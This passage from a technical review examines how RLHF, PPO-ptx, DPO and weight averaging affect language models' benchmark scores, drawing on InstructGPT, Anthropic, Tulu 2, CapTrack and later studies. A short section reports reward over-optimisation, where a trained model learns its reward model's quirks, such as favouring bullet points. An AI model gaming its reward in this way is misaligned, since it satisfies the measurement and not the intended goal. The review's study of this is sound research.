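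Part of the loss may also come from scoring, since extra words lower scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation. The SQuAD prompt also required the exact phrase "Not in background" when the passage held no answer, so a polite explanation that the passage doesn't say would have scored badly. For HellaSwag, the model's answer was whichever of the given endings it assigned the highest probability, so a chatty style doesn't lower the score. HellaSwag had the smallest loss of the four, but a change in writing style can't explain that loss.

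### Pretraining text and a penalty 100 times stronger

To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the RLHF objective. PPO-ptx maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\tfrac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty. The second part is ordinary next-token prediction on passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. At each step the algorithm adds the updates from both parts. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote during reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. Labellers liked the resulting models about as much as the plain PPO models.

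On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a $\gamma$ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP, and the researchers chose 27.8 for all sizes. The recovery was less complete at 175 billion parameters. Without worked examples, PPO-ptx recovered 78% of the SQuAD loss and 69% of the translation loss, but only 15% of the DROP loss. It scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

If reward maximisation without enough constraint causes the losses, a stronger KL penalty should prevent them. In an appendix experiment that bears on this, Ouyang and colleagues removed the pretraining term and trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with a range of KL coefficients up to 2.0, 100 times their default of 0.02. They also changed the reference model to GPT-3, so the penalty pulled directly towards the model whose scores they wanted to recover.

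Scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover at any KL coefficient tested, even 2.0. Ouyang and colleagues published the sweep as a graph, without a table of scores. The original gaps were not especially large. With the default settings and no worked examples, the PPO model of this size scored 6.6 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 3.0 below on DROP; with examples, the gaps were 10.8 and 3.8. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results.

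The penalty clearly had an effect, because the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. At $\beta = 0.02$, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the optimal odds of the better answer by $e^{50}$, which is effectively no constraint, but at $\beta = 2$ the factor is only 1.6. Optimising for a reward that changes the model so little should lower its benchmark scores only slightly.

The experiment therefore counts against weak constraint as a full explanation, but two features of its design mean that a revised version could still be right. First, training started from an SFT model that had probably already lost some points, and a penalty towards that model can at best preserve its scores. Second, a penalty towards GPT-3 could in principle recover the points lost in SFT too, but it acts only on the prompts used in training. Of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, 46% asked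 the model to generate text, while 2.6% asked questions about a supplied passage, as SQuAD and DROP do. The model could stay close to GPT-3 on requests for stories and still drift from it on reading comprehension. Pretraining text is far more varied, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the pretraining data were critical to recovering the lost scores.

Another appendix result gives the reward-maximisation account more support. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of PPO-ptx training for the smallest model, its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them during training, across three random seeds. Longer training therefore lowered the scores even with pretraining text in the mix, though the experiment doesn't show whether the growing reward or the larger number of updates caused the decline.

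### Larger models that gained

Anthropic published nearly the opposite result a month after InstructGPT, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on people's judgements of which answer was more helpful or less harmful. They compared each model with its pretrained version on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and two sets of school science questions.

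Small models lost accuracy on a wide range of tests, a loss that Bai and colleagues describe as a severe alignment tax. The 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher after RLHF when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had some. This suggests that RLHF mostly taught the larger models to identify the task from the question alone, whereas worked examples would already have made the task clear to the pretrained models. The larger models did worse only on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

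Bai and colleagues also applied the same training to models already fine-tuned on code, and their HumanEval scores went up even though the preference data came from natural-language conversations. The researchers think the scores rose because the models had become better at following instructions.

After RLHF, large models' benchmark scores rose at Anthropic and fell at OpenAI. Bai and colleagues suggest that size protects a model from such losses, citing earlier work in which larger networks forgot less. InstructGPT doesn't fit this explanation, because its losses on SQuAD grew with size. Without worked examples in the prompt, the PPO models scored 6.6 points below GPT-3 at 1.3 billion parameters, 11.2 below at 6 billion and 20.6 below at 175 billion.

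Several other differences could explain the contrast:

- Anthropic's models had no SFT stage. They went through a lighter step called context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if a fixed prompt were always present.
- The tests were mostly different, and Anthropic's consisted largely of multiple-choice questions, which don't penalise wordy answers. But HellaSwag was in both sets, and it rose at Anthropic and fell at OpenAI.
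- OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for every size, so its largest language model was almost 30 times bigger than the model judging it. Anthropic trained much larger reward models and found that these were harder to exploit.
- The people giving feedback, their instructions and the prompts all differed.

Any of these could matter, and the published scores can't say which. They do rule out the claim that RLHF always lowers benchmark scores.

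Bai and colleagues also looked for reward over-optimisation. They split their preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained language models against one and scored them with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the language model was learning that reward model's quirks. These runs were separate from the benchmark comparison, so they don't show whether benchmark scores began to fall at the same point.

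OpenAI's next comparison showed almost no change. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams for GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the final one 74.0%. Individual exams moved much more:

| Exam | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
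| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT reading | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

These exams are short, so a few questions can change the percentage a lot. The SAT mathematics percentages match 53 and 50 correct answers out of 58, and the GRE percentages match 23 and 27 out of 40. Changes of this size could easily be chance, so the average is a better guide, but it covers only multiple-choice questions. OpenAI left out the written answers because its way of collecting them favoured a model that follows instructions. InstructGPT had lost the most on written answers.

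### Averaging the weights in OpenLLaMA-3B

The studies described above measured losses relative to the pretrained model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2024, uses the SFT model as its baseline. The researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on people's conversations with ChatGPT, then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

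Most of the experiments used rejection sampling, a simpler substitute for PPO. In each round, the model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model selects the best answer to each prompt, and the model learns to imitate the selected answers. This method has no KL penalty, so it is closer than standard RLHF to the unlimited reward maximisation described in the argument.

As reward rose over the ten rounds, reading and translation scores fell steadily, while scores on common-sense tests such as ARC and PIQA rose at first and then fell. The later fall is consistent with the idea that too much optimisation eventually harms any skill.

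The researchers also ran PPO with KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values reduced the drop in benchmark scores but did not eliminate it, much as in the InstructGPT sweep, which covered a far wider range. Below 0.05, training collapsed across more than 20 runs. Models suddenly refused to answer or left sentences unfinished before they reached the reward achieved at 0.05.

The paper states that DPO causes a smaller alignment tax than other methods, in line with an earlier study. But rejection sampling consistently beat DPO when the researchers directly compared how much reward each method gained for a given loss in test scores. Both findings can be true if DPO changes the model less and also gains less reward. The researchers add that the comparison is unfair to DPO, because DPO doesn't train on the reward used to judge it.

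What worked best against the losses was averaging. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before RLHF and $\theta$ for the weights after it, the averaged model has weights

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

The averaged model is the SFT model at $\alpha = 0$ and the RLHF model at $\alpha = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ restores the old scores completely, so methods have to be judged by how much reward they keep as well. For a given level of reward, averaged models kept higher test scores than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, and the KL penalty in PPO. Replaying pretraining text, as in PPO-ptx, did better than averaging on reading but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as preference data.

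The researchers recommend $\alpha = 0.2$ and report that it reduces the losses without lowering the reward. The reward result is surprising, because by the formula above this setting gives the RLHF weights only a fifth of the total.

One experiment suggests that higher reward need not mean more forgetting. When the researchers averaged the lowest third of the network's layers with their pre-RLHF versions and left the other layers unchanged, reward and test scores both improved. They saw the same with rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. At least some of RLHF's changes to those low layers therefore harmed old skills without increasing reward. The researchers propose that low layers hold basic features that all tasks share, such as representations of words, so combining two versions gives every task more features to use.

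They then gave each third of the network its own proportion and tried this on Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO. Its average reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, while its common sense score barely changed. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. The gains are small, but they suggest that DPO had also caused some avoidable damage.

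### Reports from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers often start from a released chat model. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which proposes a new training method, objects to this practice because developers have already tuned such models to balance many benchmarks. If someone then trains Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a narrow set of conversations and reports a higher chat score, readers don't learn where the model has regressed. The paper's own experiments therefore start from models that have had only SFT.

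Two reports found no loss in benchmark scores. *QA-LIGN* (2025) replaces the single reward with separate rewards for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This method raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.09% over an uncensored baseline, with comparable gains on tests of science and common sense. A DPO model trained for 800 steps did about equally well on GSM8K, so avoiding a loss there did not require separate rewards.

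*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) tested the effect of replacing 5% of the training mix with data aimed at good behaviour. The resulting model scored 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for the baseline, and 30.5% against 23.4% on the software engineering test SWE-Bench Pro. The baseline was another reinforcement learning run with the same amount of computing. The result therefore shows that this data did not reduce capability compared with other data, but not whether both runs lowered some scores relative to the model before training.

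Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating a cause in *R-Align*. They trained Qwen3-8B twice with the same setup, changing only the reward model. Both reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were language models that write out their reasons before choosing the better answer. They scored almost the same on three standard tests of how well they pick the answer people prefer: 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% for Qwen3-14B, and 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% for RRM-32B.

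Reward rose steadily in both runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the judge and the other with RRM-32B. The trained model's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues trace the difference to the reasons the reward models gave. A reward model may correctly choose a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but do so because the reply has bullet points. A language model trained with a reward model that favours bullet points will learn to write them. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each written reason with a reference explanation. RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the test, and Qwen3-14B for 20% to 40%.

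With only two reward models, the unsound reasons might have been a side effect of some other difference between them. But Lai and colleagues also trained new reward models to give sound reasons, and language models trained with these did better in all four areas than those trained with ordinary ones. The experiment supports the premise that losses depend on what the reward leaves out or gets wrong. It also shows that a single before-and-after result can establish little about RLHF, since the run with RRM-32B alone would have seemed to prove that RLHF destroys capabilities, and the run with Qwen3-14B alone that it improves them.

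## Benchmark scores before and after DPO

DPO has generally left scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU almost unchanged. Mathematics scores have risen or fallen by several points, depending on the starting model, the preference data and the variant of DPO. Some of the largest losses have been on questions in languages other than English. The baseline in these comparisons is usually the SFT model or a released chat model.

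### Early evidence from Zephyr and Tulu 2

Zephyr-7B was one of the first open chat models trained with DPO. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*ZEPHYR*, 2023) first ran SFT on Mistral-7B, an open pretrained model, using about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO using UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

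After one pass of DPO over the preference pairs, Zephyr had overfitted strongly and ranked the training pairs almost perfectly. According to Azar and colleagues, DPO has no natural stopping point in this situation. Yet the best version of Zephyr was trained with three passes of DPO. Longer DPO training made the model worse only when the SFT stage had also lasted more than one pass.

Tunstall and colleagues measured the effect of overfitting only on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4. They acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, even incorrect ones. They ran MMLU, HellaSwag and two other academic tests only on the finished Zephyr model, to compare it with other developers' models. Their results therefore show that a model can overfit its preference pairs and still improve at chat, but not how overfitting affects knowledge or arithmetic.

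A few weeks later, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the Zephyr recipe to larger models and reported scores from before and after DPO. The models, called Tulu 2, were versions of Meta's Llama 2 at three sizes, each trained with SFT and then three passes of DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
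| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts per problem | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |

Ivison and colleagues conclude that DPO greatly improved open-ended answers without degrading the models' capabilities. This is fair for MMLU and HumanEval, but not for TydiQA, a multilingual reading test on which the 13-billion-parameter model lost 13.5 points and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 17.8. The average of the five tests other than AlpacaEval fell by 0.2 points for the smallest model, 2.1 for the 13-billion model and 4.2 for the 70-billion model. TydiQA accounts for all of the fall at 13 billion parameters and most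 of it at 70 billion.

The changes on GSM8K are too small to interpret. All the GSM8K scores in the paper are multiples of half a point, as they would be on a sample of 200 questions. On a sample of that size, the 3.5-point gain at 13 billion parameters would be seven more correct answers.

The pattern on TydiQA resembles InstructGPT's losses on SQuAD, which also grew with model size. Both tests use F1, which penalises extra words, so fuller answers may have lowered the Tulu models' scores even when they were correct. DPO lengthened the smallest Tulu model's AlpacaEval answers by 15%, but that model lost less than two points on TydiQA. Alternatively, the larger models may have become worse at languages other than English, because the preference data rewarded helpful answers to general requests and did nothing to preserve those skills. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which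 explanation is right.

### Gains and losses in mathematics

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) made a much wider comparison in *Sail into the Headwind*. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with DPO and more than a dozen other direct methods, and ran eight benchmarks on each resulting model.

Two of their four settings started from an SFT model and used preference pairs from an existing dataset, either HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 usable pairs) or UltraFeedback (about 61,000). The other two started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's own training. This model generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a pair.

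The table gives GSM8K accuracy for some of the methods. DPO, IPO and χPO use a reference model, while ORPO, SimPO and CPO do not. χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty.

| Method | SFT model, HelpSteer2 | SFT model, UltraFeedback | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HelpSteer2 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 37.1 | 47.3 | 75.3 |
| DPO | 32.5 | 52.8 | 76.4 |
| DPO with an added SFT term | 42.1 | 55.0 | 74.7 |
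| IPO | 43.8 | 46.8 | 75.8 |
| χPO | 41.7 | 54.8 | 75.2 |
| ORPO | 15.6 | 48.9 | 75.9 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 42.8 | 74.3 |
| CPO | 44.2 | 40.2 | 75.7 |

Scores fell by 4.6 points after DPO with one dataset and rose by 5.5 with the other, although the two starting models had the same architecture and pretraining. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score hardly changed under any method. With about 1,300 test questions, differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

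Some published rows look like copying errors. In the UltraFeedback setting, DPO and SimPO have identical scores on all seven tests other than GSM8K. In the fourth setting, the DPO row is identical to another method's row from the third. The UltraFeedback column may therefore be unreliable, and the fourth setting can't be used for DPO.

The results partly support the idea that moving away from the starting model lowers scores. Across the two settings with an SFT model, seven methods with a reference model produced 14 GSM8K scores, and only two were lower than before training, by 4.6 and 0.5 points. Five methods without a reference model produced ten scores, and five were lower, by 4.5 to 21.5 points. But CPO, which has no reference model, gained 7.1 points with HelpSteer2 and lost 7.1 with UltraFeedback. Training without a reference model may make a loss more likely, but the data and the rest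 of the method clearly matter too.

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to stop optimising at a point where DPO continues. With HelpSteer2, this restraint protected the model's mathematical ability. IPO raised GSM8K by 6.7 points, whereas DPO lowered it, and IPO improved AlpacaEval scores slightly more than DPO did. With UltraFeedback, IPO barely changed any benchmark and its AlpacaEval score was less than half of DPO's, because the restraint mostly prevented the model from learning.

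The average score can barely change even when individual benchmark scores change a lot. With HelpSteer2, DPO raised the mean of the eight benchmarks from 53.5 to 53.7. Scores fell by 4.6 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on Winogrande (a common-sense test), 1.4 on MMLU and 0.9 on ARC, but rose by 7.5 on IFEval. SimPO's average rose by half a point despite a fall of 13.7 on GSM8K, because its scores rose by 10.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and by 6.9 on IFEval.

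Gains on TruthfulQA after training on UltraFeedback need particularly careful interpretation. Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA prompts, so they left TruthfulQA out of their DPO comparison. In Rashidinejad and Tian's UltraFeedback setting, several methods gained ten points or more on TruthfulQA.

Preference training can improve instruction-following, as measured by IFEval, in a model that is weak at it and reduce it in a stronger one. DPO raised the IFEval score of the SFT model trained on HelpSteer2 from 33.6 to 41.1, but barely changed that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which went from 54.4 to 54.1. Most other methods lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score, some by more than four points.

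One of the paper's sample answers suggests how a preference for thoughtful-sounding replies could lower scores on word problems. In a riddle, two racehorses named One One and Two Two each win a race, and the model has to say how many horses are in the story. Before preference training, it answered two. After SimPO, it speculated about other horses in the races and concluded that the number was unknown. This is a single example, but extra deliberation of that kind would lower GSM8K scores.

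Rashidinejad and Tian also offer an explanation of losses that doesn't depend on the model changing much. Because the worse answer sometimes wins a comparison, a good answer that appears only once or twice in the data can look bad by chance, and training then lowers its probability. They construct an example with three possible answers in which the starting model is already the best one available, and prove that DPO makes that model worse with a probability of at least 10%, whatever the value of $\beta$. The proof concerns true reward, not benchmark scores, but a preference dataset with only a handful of mathematics questions could have the same problem.

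POWER-DL counters this by gradually reducing the influence of labels on rarely compared answers. A model trained with it on HelpSteer2 won 31.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons after a correction for length, compared with 18.5% for DPO, and its GSM8K score fell by only 0.6 points. A model can therefore improve greatly at chat while losing little in mathematics.

DPO can also undo what a model learned in SFT. Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, tried to specialise Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, in statistics. They trained the pretrained version on statistics texts, then ran SFT, then DPO on pairs of answers generated with Google's Gemini. In a second attempt, they added general instruction training before the statistics SFT.

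| Stage | GSM8K, first attempt | GSM8K, second attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| After statistics texts | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| After general instruction training | not used | 26.7 |
| After statistics SFT | 33.9 | 36.5 |
| After DPO | 27.9 | 27.0 |

DPO removed all of the gain from SFT and left both models slightly below the pretrained one. Scores on ARC changed by less than half a point, so DPO did not cause large losses on every benchmark. Zeng and Huang suggest that the models were too poor at following instructions to learn from preferences. But the second model had received extra training in following instructions, and it lost 9.5 points, compared with 6.0 for the first.

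In a third attempt, Zeng and Huang started from Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model, which scored 64.4 on GSM8K. This time SFT lowered the score, to between 50.8 and 58.5 across eight versions with different mixtures of data. One version trained for a single pass on only GSM8K's own training problems, and its accuracy on the test problems still fell to 55.1. The model may have replaced its own way of working through a problem with the terser solutions in the dataset.

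### CapTrack's comparison of SFT and DPO

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) examined a much broader range of behaviour in *CapTrack*. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. They trained each model with SFT alone, with DPO alone, and with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT data held 60,000 examples, half of them from the specialist field, and the preference data held 126,000 pairs, 40% of them from that field. Each stage made one pass through its data.

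The researchers then ran 28 benchmarks and sorted the results into three groups:

- "Can" covers what a model is able to do when the prompt is ideal. It includes knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning, and how well these hold up when the question is reworded or in another language.
- "Will" covers what a model does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, how long its answers are and how it formats them.
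- "How" covers the reliability with which a model carries out instructions, including required formats, the use of software tools, conversations over several turns, and citations.

The results are percentage changes from the original model's score, so a fall from 60 to 54 counts as −10%. This makes different tests comparable, but, as the researchers acknowledge, the same loss in points looks smaller for a model that started with a higher score. A five-point loss is about 6% for a model that scored 80 and 12.5% for one that scored 40.

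SFT changed the models far more than DPO did. To check that the data were not responsible, Thede and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. The average decline was 12.66% for SFT. For DPO, it was between 2.4% and 2.7%, whether or not these conditions were matched.

The 12.66% covers more than falls in test accuracy, because CapTrack counts any systematic drift that may make a model worse to use, including shorter answers and fewer bullet points. Some of the largest changes were stylistic. SFT on legal data made the Gemma models' answers 39% less wordy by CapTrack's measure and the Llama models' 36% less, though a lawyer might prefer the shorter answers.

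The results for knowledge and reasoning are closer to what this report calls capability regression. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, SFT on legal data lowered the Llama models' scores by 4.3% and the Gemma models' by 11.3%, with most of the loss in mathematics and code, while DPO largely preserved the scores. On reasoning, the Llama models lost 8.2% after SFT and 1.2% after DPO. The Qwen models changed little under either method. The changes had no consistent relationship with model size.

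On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the published scores average out to a gain of 4.3% from DPO and 2.3% from SFT, so DPO did not avoid losses merely by teaching the models less. DPO did less well on a medical test of whether a research passage claims cause or correlation. SFT did better than DPO for all seven models, and DPO made two of them worse than before.

DPO again did worst in languages other than English. Multilingual stability scores fell by around 9% under DPO and by up to 29% under SFT, mainly in the Llama and Qwen models. Half of this measure comes from reading questions and half from school mathematics problems in ten languages, where the scorer only has to find the final number. DPO also made these models' answers slightly shorter. Padding is therefore a less likely explanation here than for Tulu 2, and some of the loss is probably real.

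The 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's multilingual score fell by 16.4% after training on legal data. A developer could easily miss this drop because the model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval.

DPO also made the Llama models 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests and reduced the Qwen models' scores for using software tools by 5.3%, mainly in tasks that took several turns.

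Applying DPO after SFT reversed some of the declines in scores. The Llama models' instruction-following was 13.5% below the original after SFT, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. Their coverage, the share of a reference answer's key points that their answers included, went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. Mathematics scores partly recovered, and code scores recovered less consistently.

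The scores recovered quickly even though the training used preferences and didn't target the lost skill, which suggests that SFT had partly hidden these abilities instead of erasing them. Thede and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the recovered scores might reflect padding or rigid answer patterns, and coverage in particular is easy to raise by writing more.

The DPO in these experiments may not have been standard. The training settings list a coefficient for RPO, a variant that adds an SFT-style term for the chosen answer. In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, a similar term turned DPO's drop in GSM8K score into a gain, so it may have protected the models' scores here too.

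Thede and colleagues also trained three mid-sized models with GRPO, using about 41,000 legal examples and a reward model for legal answers. Scores fell by around 4% on average in each group of capabilities, which they describe as similar to the decline with DPO. The Llama model did worse at following instructions and keeping to formats. These runs were preliminary and used different data from the DPO runs, but they show no sign that reinforcement learning does far more damage than DPO. SFT, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, was the outlier in this study.

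Thede and colleagues tested whether broader training data would reduce the losses, as it should if the losses came from skills the data covered poorly. They replaced their legal data with the same amount of general-purpose data from Tulu 3, a successor to Tulu 2. Averaged over SFT and DPO, the general data made some capabilities more stable and others less, and losses in mathematics and reasoning were slightly larger. Removing the general examples from the legal mixture also had mixed effects. Adding variety was therefore not enough to prevent the losses, though data aimed at a particular skill might still protect it.

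### Which preference pairs cause the losses

In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Kim, Lian and colleagues looked for the source of DPO's benchmark losses in individual preference pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and measured the average change in score across MMLU, IFEval, ARC, HumanEval and GSM8K. They measured the success of preference training by the share of new pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

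The results for harmlessness were:

| Training pairs | Llama, benchmark average | Llama, preference accuracy | Qwen, benchmark average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | −5.42 | +8.67 | −1.49 |
| Random 5% | −1.08 | +7.00 | −0.70 |
| 5% selected by Kim and colleagues | −0.93 | +10.82 | −0.13 |

Most of the benefit for Llama came from training on less data. Using a random twentieth of the preference pairs avoided four fifths of the benchmark loss and kept four fifths of the gain in preference accuracy. Compared with random selection, careful selection mainly improved preference accuracy.

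The choice of training pairs also matters, not only their number. Kim and colleagues tested several earlier selection methods that, like the random sample, used 5% of the data. One of them, Selective DPO, lowered Llama's score by 5.41 points, as much as training on the full dataset did. Since the random sample contained the same number of pairs, the difference between the two results must come from which pairs were chosen.

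To find out what makes a pair harmful, the researchers sorted the data by three features, divided it into fifths each time, and trained a separate Llama model on each fifth. The features were:

- The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' average log-probability per token in the reference model. A large gap in either direction counts as risky, and more so if the model already favours the chosen answer.
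- The difference in length between the two answers.
- The overlap between the pair's vocabulary and that of general benchmark tasks.

| Fifth of the data | Benchmark loss, sorted by probability gap | Benchmark loss, sorted by length difference | Benchmark loss, sorted by vocabulary overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.43 |
| Third | 0.52 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
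| Fourth | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 | 2.19 | 0.85 |

The probability gap made the most difference. Training on the riskiest fifth of the data lowered benchmark scores by 3.48 points. It also produced the smallest gain in preference accuracy, 1.75 points compared with 3.33 for the safest fifth.

Pairs the model already ranks correctly do more harm than pairs it ranks wrongly, probably because the DPO loss starts at the same value for every pair. DPO therefore pushes as hard on a pair where the model already strongly prefers the chosen answer as on any other, although there is little left to learn from it. Yang and colleagues had instead attributed the harm to pairs where the reference model favours the rejected answer.

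Length matters because the margin adds up changes over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 nats. The chosen answer gains 3 nats and the rejected one gains 1, a difference of 2 nats in the right direction, even though the model has not learned to favour the chosen answer's content. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs like this produce large updates that carry little information about quality.

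Vocabulary overlap between the preference pairs and the benchmarks for knowledge, mathematics and code had almost no effect on how far benchmark scores fell. However, the pairs least similar to the benchmark tasks raised preference accuracy by 3.80 points, while the most similar raised it by only 1.67. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure of shared skill, and every pair in this dataset came from conversations about being helpful or harmless, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of pairs built around worked mathematics problems.

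## DPO and RLHF trained on the same data

InstructGPT and Tulu 2 used different models, preferences and tests, so their score drops don't show whether RLHF or DPO lowers scores more. A fairer experiment trains the same starting model with each method on the same preferences. If the reward-maximisation argument is right, RLHF should lower scores more. But in the most detailed such experiment so far, RLHF preserved coding and reasoning scores better than DPO did.

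### Tulu 2 on five preference datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tulu 2 with DPO and with PPO on each of five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The larger datasets were cut to 60,908 pairs, and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots, supplied 20,465.

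People supplied the preferences in two of the other datasets, one built from votes on StackExchange answers and the other Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF). AI models produced the preferences in Nectar and UltraFeedback. The eleven benchmarks fall into six groups, including factuality (MMLU), reasoning (GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard) and coding (two sets of Python problems).

| Preference data | Method | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
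| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 |
| StackExchange | DPO | 55.3 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 56.2 | 92.0 | 46.7 |
| StackExchange | PPO | 55.1 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 92.6 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | DPO | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | PPO | 55.2 | 49.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 79.4 | 49.7 |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 55.2 | 47.6 | 44.2 | 60.0 | 93.4 | 46.6 |
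| HH-RLHF | PPO | 54.9 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 58.0 | 92.8 | 47.0 |
| Nectar | DPO | 55.6 | 45.8 | 39.0 | 68.1 | 93.3 | 48.4 |
| Nectar | PPO | 55.2 | 51.2 | 45.6 | 60.1 | 92.6 | 47.4 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 |
| UltraFeedback | PPO | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 |
| Average, PPO minus DPO | | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

Each method has 15 scores across the factuality, reasoning and coding columns. DPO lowered eight of them relative to the SFT model, by up to 6.1 points. PPO lowered four, all on MMLU and none by more than half a point. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowered the coding score by 1.6 points, whereas PPO raised it by 1.3. Neither method lowered the reasoning score on average, but PPO raised it more.

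Several of the averages depend heavily on a single dataset. PPO's whole safety advantage comes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO lost 24.5 points and PPO lost 12.4. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's reasoning advantage and nearly half of its coding advantage. After training on Nectar, the coding score fell from 45.1 to 39.0 with DPO and rose slightly to 45.6 with PPO.

Part of the coding gap may come from how varied each model's attempts were rather than from skill. A problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts passed the tests, so a model that makes similar attempts is at a disadvantage.

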